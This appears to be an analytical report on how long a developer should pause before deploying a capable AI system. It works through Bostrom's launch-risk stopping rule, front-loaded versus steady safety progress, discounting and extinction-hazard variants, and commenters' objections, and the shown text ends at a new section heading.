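# Diminishing returns to safety research during an AI pause: whether risk falls fastest at the start

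## What a pause phase is, and three shapes that safety progress can take

An AI pause is a period in which developers who could go further with an AI system choose to wait, usually so that safety research can catch up. Some well-known proposals would halt development itself. This report is about a later pause, in which a developer has already built a very capable system but keeps it out of general use while researchers study it, try to make it misbehave, and fix the problems they find. How long such a pause should last depends partly on how quickly this work reduces risk, and on whether that rate holds steady, so that a pause twice as long would remove twice as much risk.

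In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that most of the achievable safety gains come early, in a burst of progress once researchers have the real system to work with, and that the work then slows down. Partly for that reason, he concludes that short pauses are often best.

### The pause phase and launch risk

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. Phase 1 runs from today until artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes technically deployable. He leaves AGI without a precise definition because his argument does not depend on one. Phase 2, called the "pause phase" here, is any further delay that someone chooses between that point and deployment at scale. A developer whose system does not work yet is still in Phase 1, however long the wait, and a delay that nobody chose does not count as a pause.

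Bostrom expects the pause phase to be easier to control than Phase 1, whose length depends on technical difficulty and competition for investment. He sketches three ways a pause could happen. A front-runner could use its lead over competitors to pause, a government could impose a moratorium, or several states could agree to one. The front-runner's pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimates that current leads are a few months.

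He also admits that there may be no single launch date, since companies release systems in stages and firms adopt them gradually. For example, a company that lets a few hundred supervised customers use its system has partly launched it. He assumes a single date for simplicity and expects his main points to hold in messier cases.

Launch risk is the probability that deploying the system on a given date would cause a catastrophe. Bostrom defines the catastrophe as human extinction or, more generally, the death of some fraction of humanity. The same project might have a launch risk of 20% on the first day of the pause and 10% a year later. The risk curve plots launch risk against the length of the pause. It excludes the deaths and dangers that people face while they wait, which count separately as harms of waiting.

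Safety work both changes the system and gives people information about it. Bostrom covers both with a single rate of progress in most of his models and separates them only in a later one, where tests can pass or fail. Repairs lower launch risk, but a test result can move the estimate of that risk either way, and a bad result in the third month may leave everyone more worried than they were on the first day. That result is still useful if the developer then holds the system back. A smooth, falling risk curve is therefore best read as an average over the ways a pause might go, and the curve for a real pause could be much more jagged.

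### Two senses of "diminishing returns"

Suppose that launch risk starts at 20% and that each year of safety work halves the remaining risk. The risk falls to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. The first year removes 10 percentage points, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Doubling the pause from one year to two therefore increases the total reduction by only half, from 10 points to 15.

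These are diminishing returns in the everyday sense, but the researchers in the example are as good at halving the risk in the third year as in the first. They remove fewer points only because fewer points remain.

In the example, each year of safety work removes the same share of the remaining launch risk. That share is the proportional rate. Returns diminish in the strict sense when the proportional rate falls, so that halving the risk a second time takes longer than halving it the first time.

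Bostrom writes the constant-rate case as

p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g),

where p₀ is the launch risk at the start, t is the time in years and g is the share removed per year. For g = 50%, r is about 0.69. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving takes up the same distance, this curve is a straight line. Doubling the pause doubles the number of halvings, although it does not double the points removed. His model of changing rates keeps the same form and adds up a different r for each stretch of time, so a fall in the rate from one stretch to the next is front-loading in the strict sense.

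*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls a 50% yearly reduction in risk "brisk" and a 10% reduction "moderate". At 10% a year, a 20% risk falls to 18%, then 16.2%, then about 14.6%. Over three years, this decline is hard to tell from a straight line even on an ordinary scale, so diminishing returns in the everyday sense are barely visible when progress is slow.

### Steady, front-loaded and back-loaded progress

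Progress is steady if the proportional rate stays constant over a pause, front-loaded if it falls, and back-loaded if it rises. The numbers below are invented for illustration. All three cases start at 20% and end at 2.5%.

| Progress | Share of remaining risk removed in years 1, 2 and 3 | Launch risk after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50%, 50%, 50% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
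| Front-loaded | 75%, 37.5%, 20% | 5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Back-loaded | 20%, 37.5%, 75% | 16% | 10% | 2.5% |

A developer who is certain to wait three years launches at the same risk whichever row is true, but one who can wait only one year launches at 5% under front-loaded progress, 10% under steady progress or 16% under back-loaded progress. A second year would lower those risks by about 2, 5 and 6 points respectively. The shape therefore matters a lot for how long a pause should be, even among people who agree about how much safety work can eventually achieve.

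Doubling the length of a pause would double the risk removed only if risk fell in a straight line, say from 20% to 15%, 10%, 5% and zero in successive years. The share of the remaining risk removed each year would then be 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%. Assuming that risk removed grows in proportion to time therefore means assuming a rather extreme case of back-loaded progress.

Mildly back-loaded progress can also look front-loaded. If researchers remove 40% of the remaining risk in the first year, 45% in the second and 50% in the third, a 20% risk falls by 8 points, then 5.4, then 3.3. The yearly reductions shrink even though the proportional rate rises. In general, if r(t) is the continuous proportional rate and p(t) is the remaining risk, risk falls at r(t) · p(t) per year, which shrinks whenever r′(t) < r(t)². A flattening risk curve is therefore weak evidence of front-loading, because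 steady progress and much back-loaded progress also produce one.

Front-loading also comes in degrees. Risk could fall quickly at first and then barely at all. Or each halving could take twice as long as the one before, so that risk halves after one year, again after two more years and again after another four. Progress can therefore be front-loaded without the useful work ending within months.

Writers on AI pauses often describe their disagreement with the words "convex" and "concave", but use them inconsistently. A risk curve that drops steeply and then flattens is convex, while the matching curve of safety gained, which climbs steeply and then flattens, is concave. Some people say "convex" to mean that the gains come late, because they are picturing the curve of safety gained even while they talk about risk. Even if everyone used the risk curve, "convex" would not distinguish steady progress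 from front-loaded progress, because the risk curve is convex under both. The terms "steady", "front-loaded" and "back-loaded" describe the proportional rate and make clear which curve is meant.

### Time, effort and money

A pause provides calendar time. The safety progress made in that time depends on who is working, what they work on, and which tools they have. People can easily mistake a claim about effort or money for a claim about time.

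Returns to effort, meaning what an extra hour of research adds, can diminish sharply while progress over time stays steady. Suppose each halving of launch risk takes twice as much research as the last, so the first takes one unit of work, the second two and the third four. With difficulty fixed this way, the shape of progress depends on how fast the team's work grows. If the team does one unit a year throughout, the halvings take one, two and four years, and progress is front-loaded. If it doubles its work every year, it achieves one halving a year and progress is steady. If its work grows faster still, progress is back-loaded.

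Bostrom remarks that researchers explore the most promising interventions first, which suggests that each additional unit of effort yields less progress. Progress will be front-loaded over time only if the amount or quality of research also grows too slowly during the pause to make up for the harder problems. He expects researchers to use the system's own capabilities to speed up safety work, which would add to effort, perhaps by a lot. The shape of the progress curve therefore depends substantially on whether that help arrives all at once or builds up over the pause.

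Adding researchers cannot fully make up for less time either. A hundred researchers working for a year and twelve hundred working for a month put in the same number of researcher-months, but the larger group cannot run a six-month experiment and has less chance to use one result to plan the next study.

Returns to money are different again. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, sketches the general problem, though his subject is the output of the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He treats labour and money as separate inputs that substitute poorly for each other, with decreasing returns once the movement passes a certain size. He adds that an S-shape might fit better, with increasing returns at first and a plateau later, and that a proper model would also include changes over time. He notes that he is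 not an economist, but poor substitution seems right for a pause. If only forty people understand the system well, a large new budget may buy computing power in the first week but very few additional experts.

In practice these quantities tend to change together. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the time available is a leading company's lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, there is little institutional support, and a small team inside a company works with limited computing power. Going from Plan C to Plan A adds years, but it probably also brings in many more researchers and institutions, so comparing the two would show little about the value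 of the extra years alone. Drawing a risk curve therefore requires stating how staff, computing power and tools change during the pause.

### Where the claim of early gains comes from

The idea of saving safety work for the last stretch is older than the 2026 paper. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists it among the reasons people give against slowing AI down. They argue that if safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists, the best plan may be to get as close as possible, then stop and do the work. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Davidson also prefers an international pause in two years to one now, because more capable AI could greatly speed up work on the relevant problems.

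These arguments are about when a pause should begin, not how the rate of progress changes during it. If researchers work much faster once they have the finished system, a month of the pause phase would be worth more than a month of Phase 1. But the first month of the pause may be worth no more than the twelfth, because the higher rate might last for years.

Bostrom also claims that the rate soon drops. His argument, which takes a few paragraphs, is that having the real system to study is new only at first and that the easier problems run out. He then builds the falling rates into his model as inputs, without estimating them from data. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate too much on the specific numbers. Because the model assumes that progress is front-loaded, it can be used to calculate how long a pause should be in that case, but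 not to test the assumption.

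## When one more month of waiting is worth its cost

A developer who holds a finished system back for another month gains some safety, but a successful launch might have prevented some of the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom measures both the gain and the loss in expected remaining years of life for people alive today. He derives a stopping rule, a condition for when the next stretch of waiting would lose more of those years than it gains. Software engineers face a similar choice when they decide how long to test a program before release.

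### Deriving the rule

Bostrom assumes that before launch the average person has about 40 years left, which he models as a constant yearly chance of dying, m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, he assumes that new medicine gives everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁ = 1/1400, or about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The risk that a launch fails falls exponentially with the length of the wait, as p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt).

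If launch happens at time t, a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t)) · (1/m₁).

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating gives

E′(t) = (e^(−m₀t)/m₁) · [p(t) · (m₀ + r) − (m₀ − m₁)].

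The factor in front is always positive, so waiting pays for as long as

p(t) · (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

The same condition is easier to read in another order:

r · p(t) + m₁ > m₀ · (1 − p(t)).

The term r · p(t) on the left is the launch risk that safety work removes per year. The right side is the yearly chance of dying while waiting, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, because someone who dies during the wait misses the 1,400 years only if the launch would have worked. The small m₁ on the left accounts for the waiting time itself, since a year of waiting is still a year of life.

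Suppose launch risk starts at 50% and safety work halves it every year. The first month of waiting removes about 2.8 percentage points of risk. A person has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in that month, and the launch would have failed half the time anyway, so the delay lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by about 0.1 points. Overall, the month raises their expected remaining life from 700 years to about 738. Later months remove less risk, and the expected loss from dying before launch grows because the launch is more likely to succeed. After 3.9 years the risk is down to 3.4%. Another month would remove about 0.2 points of risk and lower the person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 0.2 points, so the developer should launch.

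Solving the condition for p gives the launch risk at which waiting stops paying:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. With risk halving every year, a project that starts at 20% and one that starts at 95% should both launch at 3.4%, the first after 2.6 years and the second after 4.8. The wait is the time that risk takes to fall from p₀ to p*:

t* = (1/r) · ln(p₀/p*), or zero if p₀ is already below p*.

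If the best delay in Bostrom's model is three years today, it will be two years a year from now, because launch risk will have fallen in the meantime. A commenter on the forum version of his paper worried that it would still be three years, and that the launch would never come, because the model is always applied to whoever is alive at the time. Bostrom does describe other ways a delay could become indefinite. People who fear imminent dangers more than distant ones may put off the launch each time the date approaches. Or the decision may always rest with people who are neither old nor sick and so can wait decades.

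### Four rates of progress from the same starting risk

The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%. The waits match those Bostrom reports, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Share of remaining risk removed per year | Launch risk at which waiting stops paying | Wait | Chance of dying during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 21% |
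| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 9% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 4% |

(One entry in Bostrom's published table seems to be a typo. For a 95% starting risk and 1% yearly progress it gives 14.3 years, but a commenter who recalculated it found about 31.4, which is what the formula gives.)

Very slow and very fast progress both lead to an early launch. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk but causes a loss equivalent to about 1.2 points, so waiting is not worthwhile even at the start. Under the rule, launching at once is best whenever risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. At 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but after 1.7 years the risk is down to about 1% and there is little more to gain. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes when risk falls by roughly 7.6% a year, which is fast enough to justify waiting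 but slow enough to take a long time.

An early launch exposes people to a 1% chance of catastrophe when progress is very fast, but a 50% chance when it is very slow. Under the rule, launching early is justified in the slow case only because waiting would lower the risk so little.

Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, is the special case in which r is zero. In that model, a launch increases life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. If safety work can halve the risk each year, the threshold drops to 3.4%.

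The formula for p* also shows why the shape of progress matters. If r changes over time, the condition above still holds at each moment with the current value of r. Suppose a project's launch risk has reached 10%. While researchers are still halving the risk every year, the project should keep waiting, because 10% is well above the threshold of 3.4%. If their progress slows to 10% a year, the threshold rises to 18.6% and the project should launch immediately, although the system is no safer than it was the day before. Front-loaded progress shortens pauses in this way, and the schedule of falling rates later in Bostrom's paper relies on this effect. If the rate might rise again, however, considering only the next month can end a pause too soon.

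### Discounting, quality of life and caution

So far every year of life has counted equally. Bostrom then changes how people value those years, in three ways.

The first is discounting, where people simply care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years of ordinary life are worth about 18. A failed launch therefore destroys something worth more than half of what a successful one would bring. Discounting by itself makes people more willing to wait, and it adds the discount rate ρ to the denominator of the formula:

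p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Better quality of life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, because each month of delay postpones it. But it also increases what would be lost in a failed launch. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the developer should still wait whenever launch risk is above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r). At 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress, that threshold is about 34%.

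The third change is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests they value the added years less than the ones they already expect. Bostrom models this with a standard utility function and takes its curvature from studies of how people value length of life. At his middle setting, doubling the discounted, quality-adjusted years a person can expect multiplies their total value by about 1.67.

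For a starting risk of 50%, his results are as follows.

| How people value the years | 1% progress a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 3% discounting, life after launch ten times as good | No wait | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
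| 3% discounting, twice as good, risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life is after launch. At 10% yearly progress, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after launch is no better than life now. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people mind postponing the improvement.

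When researchers halve the risk every year, all five sets of values imply a wait of 2.8 to 3.9 years. When they cut it by 1% a year, the waits range from zero to 29 years. People with very different values could therefore agree about a pause while safety work is progressing quickly, then disagree once it slows down.

How long a person should want to wait also depends on their age and health. Suppose again that risk starts at 50% and halves every year, and that all years count equally. By the basic rule, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait about two years, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait about four and a half. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or badly off should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would probably shorten the pause.

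### When the cost of delay is the loss of humanity's future

In Bostrom's model, waiting is harmful because people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival would count only the disasters that could end humanity during the wait, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that measures the harm of delay this way.

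Let h be the yearly background hazard of extinction, from causes against which a successful launch would protect people. Humanity has to survive the wait, and then the launch has to succeed. The best launch date therefore maximises

e^(−ht) · (1 − p(t)).

Differentiating shows that waiting pays while r · p(t) is greater than h · (1 − p(t)). The developer should stop when

r · p/(1 − p) = h.

Bostrom summarises this as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here means the chance that the launch succeeds, so this rate is not r. If the launch risk is now 1% and safety work halves it every year, r is 0.69, but the chance of success is growing by only about 0.7% a year.

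Solving for the risk gives p* = h/(h + r). Bostrom's formula takes the same form, m₀/(m₀ + r), when life after launch is infinitely valuable and nobody discounts. The two models then differ only in the hazard, which is 2.5% a year for ordinary deaths (m₀) and presumably much lower for extinction (h). If h is 0.1% a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the wait from a starting risk of 50% is about 170 years at 1% yearly progress, compared with none in Bostrom's model. The wait is about 38 years at 10% progress, compared with 9.4 in his model, 8.4 years at 50%, compared with 3.9, and 3.1 years at 90%, compared with 1.7.

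This change in what counts as a cost roughly doubles the wait when progress is fast. When progress is very slow, it turns an immediate launch into a pause of more than a century. But as long as h stays above some minimum, it is always right to launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because humanity would otherwise die out from something else.

A government could also use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole would. If it puts its own yearly chance of destruction in a war at 1%, then at 10% yearly progress it would be willing to launch once the risk fell to about 8.7%. At a hazard of 0.1%, the risk would have to fall to about 0.9%. A safety advance that cut launch risk from 12% to 5% could then end a pause that most of the world would want to continue.

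Waiting also means giving up economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He shows that the society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. He estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 years' consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they lose more by dying.

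How long the society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, it should run the AI for four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise. At a yearly risk of 2%, it should not run the AI at all in either case. Jones describes the risk figures as made up and uses them to show how sensitive the decision is.

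He finds one large exception to this caution, which is when AI also lowers mortality. The benefits are then measured in lives, as the risks are, and do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so quite high risks can be worth taking. Bostrom assumes this kind of benefit, which explains much of why his model tolerates so much risk. A person who expected AI to bring mainly wealth would have much less reason to hurry.

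Jones keeps the yearly risk constant, so his society gains nothing by pausing first. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension, which Bostrom also cites, adds economic growth without AI and a pause that lowers the yearly risk. If a pause reduced that risk from 1% to 0.9%, then by Jones's formula the more cautious society would run the AI for about 5.5 years instead of 4.5. The total risk it accepts would rise slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, because the longer use would outweigh the lower yearly risk.

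Whether such a pause is worthwhile depends on the growth it postpones. In Houlden's examples, a six-month pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either society discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger of two possible reductions in risk. When he lets the length of the pause vary, he models yearly risk as falling at a constant proportional rate, so his extension assumes steady progress, as Bostrom's basic model does.

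### Who is missing from the calculation

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting stance, which considers the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count the future generations who will never live if the launch goes wrong. Several commenters on the forum version objected strongly to leaving them out. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Others pointed out that people alive today also care about their children's lives and whether humanity continues, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out.

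Bostrom says in a footnote that launch risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so his basic model treats a 50% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of half of humanity as equally bad. In a related objection, a commenter noted that survivors in the second case could rebuild and have descendants, whereas in the first case there might be nobody left.

In his replies, Bostrom says that the paper explicitly considers only a person-affecting stance, which he would not defend as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks the stance may be one component of a more plausible view, and that philosophers normally work out what each component implies. He also remarks that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. At the top of the forum version, he warns that he has left the impersonal analysis for later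 work, which "might never get done".

That seems a fair answer to the charge that he hid the assumption. I find one critic's narrower complaint harder to dismiss. The critic said that the paper repeatedly states its conclusions without the condition, for instance when it calls surgery for a fatal illness "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence.

The omission also changes the numbers a great deal. Another commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, purely self-interested people do best by launching in 8 months, which gives them about 1,120 years of expected life. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and moves the launch to about 11 years away, which lowers launch risk from nearly 19% at the 8-month date to about 6%. The delay can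 be this long because the first few years of waiting past the 8-month date reduce expected life only slightly.

### If people stop dying at today's rate

The other long dispute is about m₀, the yearly chance of dying before launch. If medicine improves without superintelligence, fewer people will die during the wait. Suppose mortality fell to a tenth of its present level and the starting risk was 50%. By the basic rule, the wait would grow from 9.4 to about 32 years at 10% yearly progress, and from 3.9 to about 7.6 years at 50%. If mortality fell to m₁, the right-hand side of the rule would be zero, and waiting would be worthwhile as long as safety work removed any risk. Discounting and a better life after launch would still be reasons to launch eventually.

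Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment could postpone the best launch date considerably, even before anyone had received it, because people who expect the treatment soon can also expect to survive a long wait. In his example, a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline, expected within five years, might justify waiting fifty years to launch. In such a case a developer has to compare whole pauses, because a month-by-month test would use today's mortality and ignore the lower mortality expected later.

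One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The commenter argued that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but treats the one development he admits could transform his answer as a side case. His main tables therefore assume, in effect, that it will not happen. Another commenter replied that the paper does address the possibility and calculates how it would affect the length of a pause. Both are right, since the paper calculates the effect of a breakthrough but does not estimate its probability.

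In his reply, Bostrom gives reasons but no number. He says that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. In the paper he adds that clinical trials take years, while nearly general AI could quickly make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. He therefore thinks mortality is more likely to rise suddenly around that time than to fall suddenly.

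If mortality doubled instead, the same two waits would shrink to about 4.3 and 2.9 years. At 10% yearly progress, a tenfold fall in mortality lengthens the wait by about 23 years, while a doubling shortens it by about 5. A small chance of a medical breakthrough could therefore matter as much as a much larger chance that the world becomes more dangerous, so the missing probability is a real gap in the case for short pauses, especially if safety progress is slow.

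## Bostrom's front-loaded schedule and the pause lengths it gives

The basic stopping rule assumes that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. Bostrom later replaces that single rate with four, each lower than the one before, and works out the best pause length for eight scenarios. In scenario 1, the simplest, the capable system already exists and the pause starts today.

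### Four subphases

Bostrom divides the pause phase into subphases 2a to 2d. The last column follows from his rates.

| Subphase | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | What researchers do | Share of initial risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | Shape and probe the real system, and build in oversight | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | Keep working on it with AI tools, after the most obvious fixes | 52% |
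| 2c | 5 years | 5% | Tackle harder problems, about as fast as before the system existed | 40% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Do basic research or develop new kinds of system | Halves every 34 years |

The 70% is a yearly rate that lasts for only 3.6 months, so this first period removes about 30% of the initial risk (0.3^0.3 ≈ 0.70). The following year removes a quarter of the remaining risk.

About half of the initial risk therefore remains when the fast period ends after 1.3 years, so a project that starts at 50% is still at 26%. Halving the risk again, to 13%, would take almost 27 more years, because risk would fall by 5% a year for five years and then by 2% a year for more than twenty. The fast period accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction in the first 6.3 years, but for less than half of the reduction an unlimited pause could achieve.

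Bostrom describes 2a as lasting perhaps weeks to months, 2b around a year and 2c several years. He picks one length for each and keeps it the same in all eight scenarios, along with the opening burst, the year at 25% and the final 2%. The scenarios differ only in how long Phase 1 lasts (0, 5, 10 or 20 years) and in whether progress during Phase 1 and subphase 2c runs at 5% or 10% a year. He reports that short pauses are best for a wide range of risks and rates of progress, but none of his scenarios has a smaller burst, a longer one, or no burst.

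### Working out the pauses by hand

For these scenarios, Bostrom uses his fuller model, with 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch, and moderate risk aversion. The basic rule, which counts all years equally, still gives the same value for every entry in scenario 1.

By that rule, a project should launch once its risk falls below (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The thresholds for the four rates are about 2.0%, 7.8%, 31.8% and 53.7%. As progress slows, the threshold rises while the risk keeps falling, so once the risk is below the threshold, it stays below. Checking one month ahead is therefore enough for this schedule.

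A project that starts at 20% risk should wait during the opening burst for as long as its risk is above 2.0%. After 3.6 months the risk is still 13.9%, and the threshold rises to 7.8%. A year later the risk is 10.5%, still above the threshold. Progress then slows to 5% a year, which raises the threshold to 31.8%, so the project should launch.

| Initial risk | Risk after 0.3 years | After 1.3 years | After 6.3 years | Best wait |
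|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% | None |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 13.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 34.8% | 26.1% | 20.2% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 55.7% | 41.8% | 32.4% | 6.3 years |
| 95% | 66.2% | 49.7% | 38.4% | 6.3 years |
| 99% | 69.0% | 51.7% | 40.0% | 6.3 years |

If researchers kept halving the risk every year, every project that waited would launch at a risk of 3.4%. Launches are much more dangerous under the front-loaded schedule, where a project that starts at a risk of 50% launches at 26%, and one that starts at 99% launches at 40%.

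Every wait in the table also ends exactly when a subphase begins or ends, because the threshold jumps at those points. After 1.3 years, the threshold rises overnight from 7.8% to 31.8%, and every project whose risk is then between those figures should launch that day. This covers all projects with an initial risk between about 15% and 60%, so two people whose estimates differ that widely would still agree on the length of the pause if they both accept the schedule.

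The basic rule gives a wait of zero, 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years for about 78% of possible initial risks. In Bostrom's fuller model, 44 of the 56 pause lengths he lists for the eight scenarios are also one of these four values.

The jumps also explain why the basic rule and the fuller model agree so well. People who value the years differently have somewhat different thresholds, but a threshold can move quite far without moving the launch off a boundary. The agreement is weaker when the launch falls within a subphase. In scenario 2, where subphase 2c runs at 10% a year, a project that starts at 50% should launch partway through 2c. Bostrom's model gives 4.1 years, and the basic rule gives 4.5.

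Even in scenario 1, the match depends partly on luck. The project that starts at 80% reaches 32.4% at the end of 2c, just above the 31.8% threshold. That project would launch after 3.5 years, and the one that starts at 20% after about 11 months, with Bostrom's discounting and better life after launch but without his risk aversion. Adding risk aversion moves both launches back to the boundaries.

Moving a boundary in the schedule usually changes the recommended wait. If progress stayed at 25% for two years instead of one, the basic rule says that projects starting at 20% and at 50% should both wait 2.3 years. If it stayed there for only six months, both should wait 0.8 years. The 1.3-year figure therefore mostly reflects the date on which Bostrom assumes progress will slow from 25% to 5%.

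### What the burst and the slowdown each do

The schedule combines a fast start with a sharp slowdown, which have opposite effects on the length of a pause. The comparisons below are calculated from Bostrom's assumptions using the basic rule, but he does not make them.

If progress were 5% a year throughout, a project that starts at 20% should launch immediately, because it is already below the threshold of 31.8%. Adding the burst and the year at 25% makes a 1.3-year pause worthwhile.

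If the burst is kept but the later slowdown is removed, so that progress stays at 25% a year after the burst, the project that starts at 20% should wait 2.3 years instead of 1.3. One that starts at 50% should wait 5.5 years and would launch at a risk of 7.8% instead of 26%. The slowdown shortens both pauses and raises the risk at both launches.

These changes alter the total amount of progress as well as its timing, so isolating the effect of timing requires keeping the total fixed. Bostrom's first three subphases cut the risk to 40% of its initial level over 6.3 years. A steady rate of 13.4% a year would do the same. So would a back-loaded version that runs the three subphases in reverse, with five years at 5% a year, then one year at 25%, then 0.3 years at 70%. In all three versions, progress falls to 2% a year after 6.3 years.

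| Initial risk | Front-loaded | Steady | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | None | None |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | None |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

Front-loading makes the largest difference at 50% risk, where it shortens the pause by five years. The steady pause at 50% would be even longer, about 8.7 years, if progress did not fall to 2% after 6.3 years. At 80%, front-loading makes no difference. At 5%, it lengthens the pause, because a few months of very fast work justify a delay even when the risk is low, while steady work at 13.4% a year is too slow to justify any.

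A shorter pause can also end in a safer launch. When the initial risk is 20%, the front-loaded project launches after 1.3 years at 10.5% risk, while the steady one launches after 2.3 years at 14.4%. When the initial risk is 50%, the front-loaded project launches at 26% and the steady one at 20%. Whether people should welcome front-loaded progress therefore depends on the initial risk, although if the total progress were the same, they would prefer to have it earlier.

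For the back-loaded column, checking whether one more month of delay is worthwhile isn't enough, because the most effective safety work comes last. When work reduces risk by 5% a year, a starting risk of 30% is below the threshold for waiting another month. A developer who looked only at the next month would therefore launch at once, giving people an expected 980 years of remaining life. Waiting the full 6.3 years would give them about 1,057. At a starting risk of 20%, launching at once is slightly better, with 1,120 expected years compared with 1,105.

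### The same schedule with a different cost of delay

Which downsides of waiting we count can matter far more than the shape of the schedule. Suppose, as before, that the only downside is the chance that humanity goes extinct from some other cause, with an illustrative hazard h of 0.1% a year. The launch threshold is then h/(h + r).

For the first three subphases, the threshold is now below 2%. A project that starts at 20% risk should therefore wait through all of them, and it reaches 8.1% after 6.3 years. At the final rate of 2% a year, the threshold is about 4.7%. The risk takes another 26.7 years to fall that far, so the whole pause lasts about 33 years. Under the basic rule, the same schedule of safety progress gave a pause of 1.3 years.

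| Initial risk | Wait if ordinary deaths are the cost | Wait if a 0.1% yearly extinction hazard is the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 78 years |

When waiting does this much harm, the 33-year result does not depend on the order of the gains within the first 6.3 years. The front-loaded, steady and back-loaded versions all cut the risk from 20% to 8.1% over those years, and then by 2% a year. Front-loading shortens a pause only if waiting does enough harm for the pause to end before the versions reach the same risk.

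The 33-year figure depends heavily on the assumed hazard of 0.1% a year. At 0.2% the project should launch after 6.3 years, and at 1% after 1.3 years, as under the basic rule. Even at 0.1%, the last 27 years of waiting raise humanity's chance of surviving the wait and then launching successfully by less than one percentage point. That chance is 89.4% if the launch comes after 1.3 years, 91.3% after 6.3 years and 92.2% after 33.

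Someone who cares only about survival might therefore accept the 6.3-year pause for other reasons, but would have less reason to accept the 1.3-year pause, which gives a chance of survival almost three points lower than the best date does. Front-loading makes the end of a very long pause unproductive, but a very short pause is still not the best choice in this example.

### When mortality changes during the pause

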